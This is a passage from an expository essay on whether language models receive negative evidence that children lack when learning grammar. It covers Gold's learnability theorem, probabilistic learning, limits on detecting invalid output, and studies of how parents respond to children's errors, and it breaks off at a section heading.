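# Whether negative evidence gives language models an advantage over children in learning grammar

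## What negative evidence is and why it is said to favour language models

Children learn the grammar of their first language mostly by listening and talking. Nobody gives them a list of sentences to avoid, yet as adults they reject many strings of words as ungrammatical. Linguists call information about which strings do not belong to a language *negative evidence*, and since about 1970 they have argued over whether children get any and whether they need it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the debate. These models learn to produce grammatical sentences by training on text, and some linguists hold that they get the negative evidence that children lack.

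Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct in English, and put the same question to 80 adults. The models leaned towards "yes" whatever the sentence, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues called the outcome a "double mismatch": models receive rich information about wrong sentences and people do not, yet people are the ones who recognise them. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, repeated the argument after testing newer models. It comes apart into four claims:

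1. Children get no usable negative evidence.
2. Language models do get it.
3. Negative evidence should help a learner to reject ungrammatical sentences.
4. Models fail to reject them anyway.

Each of these four claims could be false while the others were true, and each needs a different kind of test. Recordings of families show how parents react to errors. What models get depends on what their developers put into the training. To find out whether negative evidence helps, a researcher can give corrections to one learner and withhold them from another just like it. Whether models fail depends on which models one tests and how one tests them. The argument needs all four claims because it relies on the learner with more help doing worse. If models never received negative evidence, their poor judgments would be much less puzzling.

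The word "usable" matters, because Dentella and colleagues grant that caregivers sometimes rephrase what a child has said. They argue that no child gets such feedback systematically, that much of it concerns pronunciation or meaning, and that it hardly ever includes a reason. The claim that the models fail has also weakened since 2023. In the later test, ChatGPT-4 beat chance on ungrammatical sentences, though it still did worse on them than people did. All the models in both tests date from 2022 and 2023.

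### Three kinds of evidence about one sentence

Dentella and colleagues give "I eated an apple" as an example of an ungrammatical sentence. A child who hears "I ate an apple" gets *positive evidence*, because someone has used the sentence and the language therefore presumably allows it. Children can mostly trust such evidence. Pinker's textbook chapter *Language Acquisition* cites an estimate that 99.93% of the speech they hear is well formed. "Well formed" here has the linguist's sense of sounding natural in conversation, so it includes split infinitives, and "he don't" in dialects that have it.

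*Direct negative evidence* is a signal that the language does not allow a particular sentence. A mother who answers "we don't say *eated*" gives it, and so does a researcher who labels a sentence "ungrammatical" in a data set. Parents more often respond in milder ways, such as a recast, which repeats the child's utterance in corrected form ("You ate an apple?"), or a clarification request ("what?"). Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, classes both as indirect negative evidence, but they count as direct here because each is a response to a particular sentence. They are harder to interpret than an outright correction, since "You ate an apple?" could equally express surprise.

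*Indirect negative evidence* is the absence of forms a learner would expect to hear, so it requires no reaction from anybody. A child who has heard "ate" hundreds of times where "eated" would have worked just as well, and has never heard "eated", infers that English does not have it. Ramscar and colleagues (2013) compare this with Sherlock Holmes's inference from a dog that did not bark when he had reason to expect it to. The expectation is essential because, as the linguist Charles Yang (2015) points out, a learner who treated every unheard form as ungrammatical could never say anything new. A child who has never heard "I ate a turnip on the stairs" has no reason to think it is bad English. Hearing "ate" also does not logically rule out "eated", since some English verbs have two past tense forms, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt".

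### Why correct sentences never contradict a grammar that allows too much

"Eated" is an *overgeneralization*, an error in which a child extends a pattern, here the ending *-ed*, to a word that does not take it. Children also say "bringed" and "gooder", and they overgeneralize whole sentence patterns, as in "Don't giggle me". These errors are rarer than they seem. According to Pinker, children of about three make them in between 0.1% and 8% of the places where they could. But many children go through a period of using both the right form and the wrong one, which is hard for a theory of learning to explain.

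Pinker explains why with pairs of circles. One circle holds the sentences that the child's grammar allows, and the other holds the sentences of the adult language. The circles may be separate, if the child says "we eated" and never anything an adult would say. They may partly overlap. The child's circle may also lie inside the adult one, if everything the child says is English but the child's grammar still lacks much of the language. In all three cases, an adult will eventually say something that the child's grammar excludes, and the child can notice that the grammar needs to change. The exception is when the child's circle contains the whole adult circle and more. A child who accepts both "I ate an apple" and "I eated an apple" can listen to correct English for years without hearing a sentence that conflicts with this grammar.

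Let T be the set of sentences in the target language and H the set that the learner's grammar allows. Positive evidence consists of sentences from T, so it contradicts the learner's grammar only when it includes a sentence outside H. If H contains all of T, this never happens. The learner's mistakes are then all sentences in H but not in T, which a correct speaker never utters. E. Mark Gold proved a related point in his 1967 learnability theorem.

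Direct negative evidence would solve the problem, since a correction identifies a sentence that belongs to H but not to T. Indirect negative evidence can also solve it if the learner's grammar includes expectations about how often people use each form. Suppose a child expects "ate" and "eated" to be equally likely. The chance of hearing "ate" ten times in a row would then be one in 1,024, so a child who tracks how often each form occurs has good reason to drop "eated", even though no single sentence has contradicted it.

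Pinker instead favours the view that if the outside world does not stop children from overgeneralizing, something in their own minds must. Linguists who believe in Universal Grammar, an inborn body of knowledge specific to language, have made the lack of negative evidence one of their main arguments. Dąbrowska objects that the problem is not peculiar to grammar. Few people have ever been told that custard is not ice cream, yet they work it out. Since children do overgeneralize and later stop, Dąbrowska thinks the question is how they recover. That seems right, and it leaves open which kind of evidence helps them do so.

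### What a language model is trained on

Given some text, a language model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "cream and", for example, "sugar" gets a high probability. The probabilities add up to one. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training works. The model gets a stretch of text and produces probabilities for the next word. The training procedure compares these with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal weights according to the size of the error. Over very many repetitions, the model's probabilities come to resemble those of the text.

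A model with only this training is a *base model*. Nothing in its training text marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, except where people have written about grammar. If the text includes "I eated an apple", perhaps in a transcript of a child talking, training raises the probability of "eated" in that position, as it would for any other word. But because the probabilities must add up to one, each "I ate" in the text also slightly lowers the probability of "I eated". Prediction training can therefore provide indirect negative evidence, but not direct negative evidence.

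Companies turn base models into chatbots by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on selected examples or rewards. The examples may be answers that people have written or rated highly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training then shifts the model towards the sort they prefer. Dentella and colleagues say that models get negative evidence at this stage. But a low rating can teach grammar only if raters mark answers down for grammar, and Dentella and colleagues observe that models' writing is largely grammatical, so raters have few errors to penalise. One of the three models in the 2023 test, text-davinci-002, was fine-tuned only on good examples, without RLHF, and its overall accuracy did not differ reliably from that of the other two.

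In 2025 Dentella and colleagues also quoted ChatGPT-3.5's reply to a question about its training, which stated that the data included both correct and incorrect sentences. This is weak support, because a chatbot's description of its own training is generated text and may not match what the company did. Even if the description is accurate, incorrect sentences without labels are not negative evidence. If a web page in the training data contains "I eated an apple", the model is trained on it as one more example of what people write, so the sentence is, if anything, misleading positive evidence.

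### Producing, preferring and judging

A speaker or a model can "know" that "I eated an apple" is wrong in at least three senses, and research on the subject often does not keep them separate. The plainest is producing the correct form, saying "ate" and not "eated". The second is giving "I ate an apple" a higher probability than "I eated an apple", which a model may do whether or not it ever writes either sentence. The third is making an explicit judgment, answering "no" when asked whether the sentence is grammatical.

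Researchers usually report probability as *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability, so less likely words have higher surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. To test for grammar, researchers compare the surprisals of a *minimal pair*, a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one feature, such as our two sentences about the apple.

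They need the pair because probability depends on much besides grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string of words *s* as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where *m* is the message that a speaker wants to convey, *g* records whether the speaker conveys it grammatically, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. An unusual message lowers the probability of a perfectly good sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, finds "The moons emerge" more surprising than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. In a well-made minimal pair the message stays nearly constant, and what remains of the difference is mostly grammar.

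Hu and colleagues tested base models on minimal pairs, and the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in roughly 80% of them. When the sentences from all the pairs were pooled, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Guessing would give 50%. So no cut-off on probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, though a model can still be sensitive to the difference between "ate" and "eated".

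To judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must also understand the question. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. Dentella and colleagues reply that a probability is only a number, which people then interpret as a verdict on grammar, and that anyone who calls models human-like should accept the tests that linguists give to humans. This is a fair reply to claims that models are human-like, but it does not support the 2023 paper's stronger conclusion that the models have not learned the relevant rules of grammar. A learner might follow a rule when producing sentences and still fail when asked about it.

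Some kinds of evidence may also help more with judging sentences, and others with producing them. The label "ungrammatical" is most directly evidence of how to use that label, whereas the steady absence of "eated" is evidence of whether to say it. Linguists who ask how children get over "eated" are mainly thinking of production, but the comparison with models relies on adults' judgments. Those adults were users of a crowdsourcing website who could read, and teachers had presumably corrected most of them for years, so they are a poor example of people without negative evidence. However, Dentella and colleagues note that linguists get reliable judgments from speakers of dying languages who may have little schooling, which suggests that classroom correction is not essential.

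### Other differences between the learners

Children and chatbots differ in many ways besides negative evidence, most obviously in how much language they receive. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the upper bound for a child at about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Dąbrowska estimates 42 million between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours a day at 3,600 words an hour. Llama-3-70B, one of the base models that Hu and colleagues used, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 350,000 times Dąbrowska's figure. Even these counts are not quite comparable. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, point out that the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models with child-sized training sets, limited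 the amount of text but not the number of times a model could go through it.

Language models still learn differently from children when they are trained on a similar amount of language. Frank fitted growth curves to the parent-reported vocabularies of 1,841 children and estimated an exponent that equals 1 if all experience counts equally. For children it was between 10.6 and 13.3, meaning that later experience counts for far more than earlier experience. For small models trained on 24 million words of speech to children, it stayed near 1. Those results concern words, not grammar, but *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for sentence structure. Its models did better than chance on several difficult constructions after only 10 million words, but then improved less efficiently than children do. Those models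 had no labelled errors to learn from, so their lower efficiency was not due to a failure to use negative evidence.

Children also talk with people. Dąbrowska describes Jim, a hearing boy with deaf parents, who learned what English he could from television and occasional play with other children. At three years and nine months, he supplied grammatical endings and function words in 37% of the places that required them, compared with 64–81% for children whose utterances were as long as his. Once adults began to talk with him one to one, he improved quickly, and before he was seven he scored above the level for his age on most measures. This doesn't show that correction helped him, because conversation also gave him speech about things he was attending to and somebody who answered.

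Children and models also differ in perception. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* summarises the critics' contrast between a child's embodied, social experience and a model's fixed body of text. Yang and colleagues note that sight, at least, is not necessary, because blind children also acquire language. A chatbot and an adult differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the contribution of negative evidence. That requires keeping the learner and the text the same and changing only the corrections.

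## Gold's theorem and what labelled examples add in principle

Gold's 1967 paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, models learning as an endless series of guesses. A language is a set of strings over some alphabet, and the learner knows a class of languages that includes the target. At each step the learner receives one piece of information and guesses which language is the target. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, after some finite number of steps, every guess is the same and correct. No one tells the learner when a guess is right, and it need not know that it has identified the language.

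Gold compared two main sources of information. A *text* presents every string of the target language at least once, in any order and with any number of repeats, and includes no other strings, so it provides only positive evidence. An *informant* presents every possible string and labels it as in the language or not, which is the most complete form of direct negative evidence. Gold proved that a learner with an informant can identify every language in a large class, the context-sensitive languages. No learner with only a text can identify every regular language, even though these form a much simpler class that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

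### A family that nobody can learn by listening

A family of toy languages shows where the difficulty lies. The alphabet has one letter, *a*. Let L1 = {a}, L2 = {a, aa}, L3 = {a, aa, aaa}, and so on, and add one infinite language, L∞, which contains every string of *a*'s. Suppose somebody claims to have a learner that identifies each of these from any text. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains how to build a text that defeats it:

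1. Present *a* again and again. This is a complete text for L1, so the learner must at some point guess L1. Otherwise it fails on L1.
2. Once it has guessed L1, present *aa* again and again. The whole sequence is now a text for L2, so the learner must at some point guess L2.
3. Then switch to *aaa*, and carry on in this way, each time waiting for the right guess before adding a longer string.

If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, it has failed on a finite language. If it always makes the next guess, the sequence contains every string of *a*'s and is therefore a text for L∞. But the learner's guesses run L1, L2, L3 and so on forever, without settling on L∞. The argument assumes nothing about how the learner works.

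A learner can identify all the finite languages in the family by always guessing the smallest one that contains everything heard so far, and a learner who always guesses L∞ will identify L∞. To identify every language in the family, a learner would have to tell from a finite sample whether longer strings are still to come.

Labels remove the difficulty. The learner can guess L∞ until the informant says "no" to some string, and from then on guess the smallest language that contains every string with a "yes". If the target is L3, the informant will eventually reject *aaaa* or something longer and accept *aaa*, and after that the guess stays at L3. If the target is L∞, the informant never says "no" and the learner keeps its first guess. In this family a single "no" to any string is enough, because it shows that the language is finite. However, the learner also needs a guarantee that the informant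 will eventually say "no" if any string is outside the language, and a teacher who lets most errors pass gives no such guarantee.

The same idea works for any list of languages, provided the learner can check whether a string belongs to a candidate language. The learner always guesses the first language on the list that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the target on at least one string, and the learner rejects the candidate when that string arrives with its label. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there. With a text, the learner gets stuck on any earlier candidate that contains the whole target and more, such as Pinker's larger circle, because no correct sentence can contradict it.

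### What the theorem leaves open

Gold's theorem is about classes of languages, not single languages, and many accounts of it miss this. Johnson quotes a well-known book on neural networks which suggests that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense. But any single language is learnable in that sense, since a learner that always guesses English is always right about English. The complexity of the sentences doesn't matter either. The toy family is unlearnable even though its strings are very simple, while an infinite class of very complicated languages is easy to learn if no two of them share a sentence, because one sentence then identifies the language.

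The theorem also covers every possible learner, including those with preferences, strategies and poor memories. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as negative evidence, without anybody correcting them. Johnson replies that such a child still falls under the theorem. Johnson is right, because Gold's standard is so strict that the learner must succeed on every text, including one designed to mislead it. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, imagine a text in which "goed" is a legitimate past tense but first appears after a billion examples of "went". A learner that had ruled out "goed" by then and stuck to that conclusion would fail, even though the inference was sensible.

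Gold also requires the learner to get the language exactly right. Chater and Vitányi point out that two native speakers probably differ over some rule of grammar, and so disagree about infinitely many sentences. By this criterion, hardly any child has learned a parent's language.

In other ways the standard is too lenient, since it sets no deadline. Children learn their language within a few years, from about 4.3 million sentences according to an earlier estimate cited by Johnson. With a fixed deadline, even choosing between two languages can be impossible. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) give the example of one language that contains all strings and another that contains only strings of even length. Whatever the deadline, the person presenting the strings can present only even-length ones until it has passed.

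These differences weaken the argument from missing negative evidence to Universal Grammar. That argument relies on the claims that languages are unlearnable without negative evidence or limits on what children can guess, and that languages are learnable, since children learn them. Johnson objects that "learnable" changes its meaning from one claim to the other. If it refers to what children do in ordinary families, then languages are learnable, but Gold proved nothing about that. If it means identification in the limit, Gold's theorem applies, but nobody has shown that human languages are learnable in this sense. There may be bizarre orderings of English sentences from which no child could learn English. It seems to me that the objection removes the proof that children need innate limits but leaves open whether they have them.

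### Learning when sentences come at random

Two years after Gold, the computer scientist James Horning assumed that sentences are drawn at random instead of chosen by a presenter who may mislead the learner. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (Clark, 2001) sets out a version of his proof. Each candidate language comes with a probability for each of its sentences, and speakers draw sentences independently according to those probabilities. Misleading sequences may still exist, but the learner only has to succeed with probability one, so the chance of meeting a sequence that defeats it must be zero.

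The proof turns on how long a learner must listen before treating a missing string as ungrammatical. Put all strings in order, shortest first, and consider the first *n*. Let *p* be the probability of the rarest of these that belongs to the language. After *m* sentences, the chance that at least one of the grammatical strings among the first *n* has still not appeared is at most

n(1 − p)^m

If the rarest grammatical string among ten makes up 1% of what people say, the chance that a sample of 919 sentences misses any of the grammatical ones is below 1 in 1,024. The learner can then assume that any of the ten it has not heard are ungrammatical, and guess the first language on its list that agrees. As it hears more, it checks more strings and more candidate languages, keeping the risk of a misleading sample in round n below 1/2^n. These risks add up to no more than 1, even over infinitely many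 rounds. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner will therefore almost surely be misled only a finite number of times, after which its guesses stay correct.

The inference that rules out "eated" also works for whole grammars. Suppose one grammar allows 10 sentences and another allows those 10 plus 10 more, with all sentences equally likely within each grammar. A learner hears 10 sentences that all fit the smaller grammar. Their probability is (1/10)^10 under the smaller grammar and (1/20)^10 under the larger one, so the sample favours the smaller grammar by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A learner who had thought the larger grammar 100 times as likely would now prefer the smaller by about 10 to 1.

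Chater and Vitányi extended this reasoning to speech in which sentences depend on one another, as they do in conversation. Their learner looks for the shortest description of everything it has heard, counting both the grammar and the sentences encoded with it. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) explain in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* that the number of bits needed to encode a sentence is its surprisal to base 2. In the example above, the smaller grammar saves one bit per sentence. If its extra restriction takes 30 bits to state, the savings offset those bits after 30 sentences.

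At each word, such a learner gives some probability to ungrammatical continuations. Chater and Vitányi proved that the expected total of these probabilities, over an infinite input, is at most K/ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates sentences with the speakers' probabilities. This total is finite, so the learner cannot keep giving "eated" a 1% chance wherever "ate" belongs forever. The proof is idealised too, because it assumes error-free input of unlimited length and a learner whose calculations no computer could carry out in full. It shows that positive evidence contains enough information to correct overgeneralisation, but not that a child or a language model can extract it.

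How much input a learner needs to acquire a real restriction is a separate question. For example, English allows "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". Hsu and colleagues describe a method that compares grammars with and without such a restriction, and uses collections of adult speech and writing to estimate when the restriction begins to save space. Their estimates ranged from months of exposure to more than a lifetime, depending on the construction. When 200 native speakers rated sentences for 15 constructions, they distinguished the good and bad versions more sharply where the method predicted faster learning, with a correlation of 0.67. This fits the theory, but rules that are simple and often relevant might be easier to learn by other methods too.

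### Why it matters how someone chose the sentences

The odds of 1,024 to 1 depend on the learner believing that speakers draw sentences from the grammar. Suppose instead that a teacher picks 10 strings at random from a list of 100 and says whether each is grammatical. All 10 happen to belong to both grammars. The teacher was equally likely to pick them whichever grammar is correct, and both grammars predict the answer "grammatical" each time, so the odds do not change. If a string is missing, the learner can infer only that the teacher did not pick it.

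*Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) calls the first situation *strong sampling* and the second *weak sampling*, and tests whether people treat them differently. Hsu and Griffiths taught 22 adults an artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order, presented as correct, six times in another, presented as incorrect, and never in the third. Half the participants heard the correct sentences from a cartoon adult who was "always correct" and the incorrect ones from a cartoon child who was always wrong. The other half saw the same sentences, guessed whether each was grammatical, and then learned the answer.

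Participants who had listened to speakers overwhelmingly rejected the verb in the order they had never heard, while most of those who had classified sentences accepted it. The difference appeared again with 50 adults and an extra verb, and with 80 adults and a language with contractions. But in the first two experiments, the groups did not differ reliably in how often they produced the unheard form. In the first, those who had classified sentences used it in only 20% of their sentences with that verb, though most of them called it grammatical, so they had evidently noticed which order was usual without treating it as a rule.

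Part of the effect may come from general caution. In the first experiment, when a verb was correct in two orders, the people who listened to speakers accepted it only about 70% of the time, while the classifiers accepted it 100% of the time. The people who listened to speakers had also heard incorrect sentences, and when Hsu and Griffiths removed these in a further experiment, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The participants were also all adults. Still, the results suggest that practice with labelled sentences may lead a learner to ignore what the absence of other sentences implies, a possibility left out of the argument about models.

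### Producing valid strings and detecting invalid ones

Gold asked learners to name a language, but speakers and language models mostly have to produce it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's misleading presenter but changed the task. After each example, the learner must output a new string, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target language. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, from positive examples alone and without feedback on its outputs. The languages must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new strings, so the theorem does not cover the family L1, L2 and so on as it stands.

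Adding every string of *b*'s to each language brings the family within its scope. The languages still differ only in how many *a*'s they allow. Gold's argument applies as before, provided the presenter mixes in the *b*'s, so no learner can identify every language from a text. But a learner can now always produce new valid strings by keeping to *b*'s, without ever finding out whether *aaaa* is allowed.

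The general algorithm is similarly cautious. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it as keeping a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each inside the one before, and taking its next string from the smallest it has considered. Once the target is in the chain, every smaller candidate lies inside the target, so its strings are valid. However, the algorithm may use an ever narrower part of the language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves that some such trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable. A speaker or model can therefore produce only grammatical sentences without being able to tell exactly which sentences are grammatical.

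Checking a model's output is harder. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect false statements, but their mathematics applies to any set of valid strings. A detector sees examples from the target language and can check whether a model might output a given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model's output includes anything outside the target language. They proved that a detector with only positive examples can succeed for a collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify those languages in the limit.

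One direction of the proof is simple, because a learner that has identified the language can test the model's strings against it one by one and will eventually reach an invalid one if there is any. In the other direction, a learner with a detector can identify the language by running the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. Examples from the target language eliminate candidates that lack some of its strings, and the detector eliminates those that contain strings outside it.

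Karbasi and colleagues proved that, with labels, detection is possible for every countable collection of languages. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any string labelled "invalid". If the model can produce an invalid string, that string will eventually arrive with its label, so the detector never needs to identify the language.

Whether errors can be detected without labels depends on the collection of languages. Detection is possible for the languages made up of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, which Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give as an impossible case. A learner can identify each of these languages by guessing the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, so by their own theorem a detector exists. Detection is impossible for the family of *a*'s and *b*'s. If a model can output every string in the largest language, the presenter can wait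 until the detector reports an error, allow one more *a*, and wait again. The detector then keeps reporting errors in a model that turns out to make none.

### Which tasks need labels

If the examples can come in any order, a learner needs labels or some other help to identify every language in a family like L1, L2, … and L∞, or to determine whether a model with unlimited output ever produces an invalid sentence. The learner can produce valid sentences itself without that help.

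Judging one particular sentence is a different task. A learner could call a sentence ungrammatical until it hears somebody use it, and grammatical from then on. On any text, this learner will eventually be right about every sentence without any labels. It would judge poorly in practice, because it would reject every grammatical sentence it had not yet heard, whereas people can judge sentences that are new to them. But it shows that the detection theorem does not settle whether grammaticality judgments require negative evidence. Performance on tests like those of Dentella and colleagues depends on how well a learner generalises from a limited sample, which none of these limit theorems covers.

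Random sampling further reduces the need for labels, but only under certain assumptions. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold when examples arrive at random. This is compatible with Horning's result because Horning's learner knows how probable each sentence is in each candidate language. Without that knowledge, a missing sentence might just be rarer than the learner supposed. Chater and Vitányi's learner does not need to know the probabilities in advance, but it achieves accurate prediction rather than exact identification. Theories of how children avoid forms such as "goed", including preemption and entrenchment, also rely on expectations about what speakers would otherwise have said.

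Karbasi and colleagues present their theorem as support for RLHF. However, the labels in the theorem are always correct and eventually cover every possible string, while human raters compare a limited number of answers and may be reacting to something other than grammar. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong ones. The theory thus supports the claim that negative evidence can help a learner reject ungrammatical sentences, but only if the labels are much more complete than any that a child or chatbot is known to receive.

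## How parents respond to children's grammatical errors

Dentella and colleagues begin their argument by claiming that children get no usable negative evidence. This could be true because parents do not react to errors, because children ignore the reactions, or because children would learn just as well without them. Many parents do respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and children can learn from a correction in an experiment. It is much less clear that corrections at home change children's grammar, and there is little reason to think that children need them.

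### Approval and comprehension

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon started the dispute in 1970 with recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents. They sorted the children's sentences into well-formed and "primitive" ones and found that the parents' rates of approval and disapproval did not differ between the two groups. The parents were reacting to whether the child had said something true. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995), which uses recordings of the same children, gives an example in which an adult answered "That's right" to "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", a sentence that lacks an article and a verb and has the wrong pronoun.

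Brown and Hanlon also considered whether children might learn from being misunderstood. If parents understood well-formed sentences more often than ill-formed ones, children would have a reason to speak grammatically. They checked whether the parents' replies to the children's questions and negative sentences made sense, and found that parents were no more likely to misunderstand the ill-formed sentences. This is not very surprising, since a parent can easily answer an ill-formed question like "What that can do?"

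For years many linguists considered the matter settled. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, objected that Brown and Hanlon had counted only a narrow range of immediate reactions to children's sentences. They recorded four two-year-olds at home with their middle-class, college-educated mothers and coded everything the mothers said in response. Their results for open approval and correction agreed with Brown and Hanlon's. Between 10% and 19% of the mothers' immediate replies expressed approval, and at most 5% were corrections. The corrections were at least as likely to follow well-formed utterances as ill-formed ones, and nearly all of them concerned meaning. For example, when a boy called Alex said "orange juice", his mother replied, "No. That one's not orange."

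A child who took "no" to mean that a sentence was ungrammatical would therefore be misled about as often as helped. Nobody in this debate now argues that parents teach grammar by saying "right" and "wrong".

### Repetitions and questions

Parents might show that a sentence is wrong without saying so. In *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (1984), Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman studied 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs in each of four age groups. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones, but mothers of three- and four-year-olds did not. Parents who repeat a sentence with a falling tone are usually confirming what the child said, while those who use a rising tone are asking whether the child meant it. The study did not distinguish between these two kinds of repetition.

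Demetras and colleagues divided four mothers' replies into repetitions, clarification questions and "move-ons", which simply continue the conversation. A corrected repetition with a rising tone, such as "You ate an apple?", counted as a clarification question, as did "what?". About half the mothers' immediate replies were move-ons and about a quarter were clarification questions, both far more common than open corrections. All four mothers most often answered a well-formed utterance by moving on, while three of the four most often answered an ill-formed one with a clarification question. Exact repetitions mostly followed well-formed utterances.

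The relation also held in the direction a child would have to use, from the reply back to the sentence. An utterance that drew a clarification question was more likely to be ill-formed than one that drew a move-on. But Demetras and colleagues counted an utterance as ill-formed if it was ungrammatical, mispronounced, unfinished or inappropriate to the situation, so the mothers were responding to several kinds of problem, only some of them grammatical. The recordings were also only 30 to 45 minutes long, although the researchers used two for one of the children.

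John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz reported a similar pattern in 1988. According to Morgan and colleagues, Bohannon and Stanowicz and several other groups agree that in the early stages of language learning, adults are more likely to recast an ungrammatical utterance, such as replying "See the ball" to "See ball". They more often repeat a grammatical utterance exactly or move the conversation on. Bohannon and Stanowicz concluded that if adults provide corrective feedback, many of the innate constraints that linguists had proposed would be unnecessary. Effect sizes are hard to compare across these studies because each group of researchers defined its categories of reply differently.

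Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) studied reformulations, which are much the same as recasts, in the speech of adults to three children learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated erroneous utterances more often than they repeated correct ones. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates, and did so more often when the children were younger. The children noticed the reformulations. They sometimes repeated the corrected part or acknowledged it with a "yeah", and they objected if the adult had misunderstood them. A child who objects to a wrong paraphrase must be comparing it with what he or she meant, which is a first step towards noticing a difference in form.

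Not every child gets this help. In *Limits on negative information in language input*, Morgan and Travis (1989) looked again at Adam, Eve and Sarah, but only at their overgeneralizations, the errors for which negative evidence should matter most. Adam and Eve heard expansions and clarification questions more often after ill-formed utterances, but Sarah did not. Even for Adam and Eve, only a small proportion of adults' replies to errors were of these kinds, and they seemed to stop while the children were still making the errors.

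Recent work has used much larger collections of speech. In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022) analysed 367,774 exchanges between caregivers and 326 English-speaking children aged 10 to 48 months. Each exchange consisted of a child's utterance, the caregiver's reply, if any, and the child's next utterance. Nikolaus and colleagues used a computer model to identify clarification requests such as "hm?" and "what, darling?". The odds of such a request were about three times as high after an unintelligible utterance as after an intelligible one. Caregivers were also more likely to reply within a second to intelligible utterances, and the child's next utterance was more often intelligible after a prompt reply.

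The sample is so large that it is hard to doubt that parents signal when they do not understand, but most of these failures to understand are not about grammar. In this study "Want play!" would count as intelligible, since a listener can tell what the child wants. "I eated an apple" is even easier to understand, so a caregiver who asks for clarification only when confused will not question it.

### Finding the error

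Suppose a child says "I eated an apple" and the mother answers, "What?" She may not have heard, or she may have thought the apple was for later. Even a child who knew the sentence was wrong would not know which part to change.

Demetras and colleagues asked six judges to decide whether mothers' clarifying replies responded to errors of pronunciation, grammar, meaning or use. The judges could reliably identify only the errors of pronunciation, such as "evelator" for "elevator". For example, when a boy called Ben said "hat", his mother asked, "She has a hat on?" She might have been unsure what he was trying to tell her, what he meant by the word, or what part it played in the sentence. The judges had a transcript and a full knowledge of English, so a two-year-old would presumably do no better.

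A recast is more informative because it gives the child a correct version to compare with the original, but adults often change several things at once. Morgan and colleagues describe a child who said "Lady hat on" and an adult who replied, "The lady has a hat on?" This adds a verb and two articles. Another child said "I want piece of it" and heard, "Here it is. Here's your piece." The reply shows that "piece" can follow "your", but it does not include the "a" that the child left out.

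Adults also rephrase children's grammatical sentences. If a child says "He turned the light on", a parent may well reply, "Yes, he turned on the light." A child who took every recast for a correction would then drop a correct word order. Morgan and colleagues point out that no word or tone of voice distinguishes a recast from other speech. A sentence is a recast because of its relation to the sentence before, so the child has to remember that sentence and compare the two. Deciding which differences are corrections seems to require some of the grammatical knowledge that the child is trying to acquire. Parents also rephrase their own sentences, which gives a child further evidence that rephrasing need not mean there was an error.

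Like parents, the informant in Gold's theorem doesn't show where the error in a sentence is, but it always correctly labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Parents' replies are less reliable, so it matters a lot how often they mislead children.

### How many times a child would have to repeat a sentence

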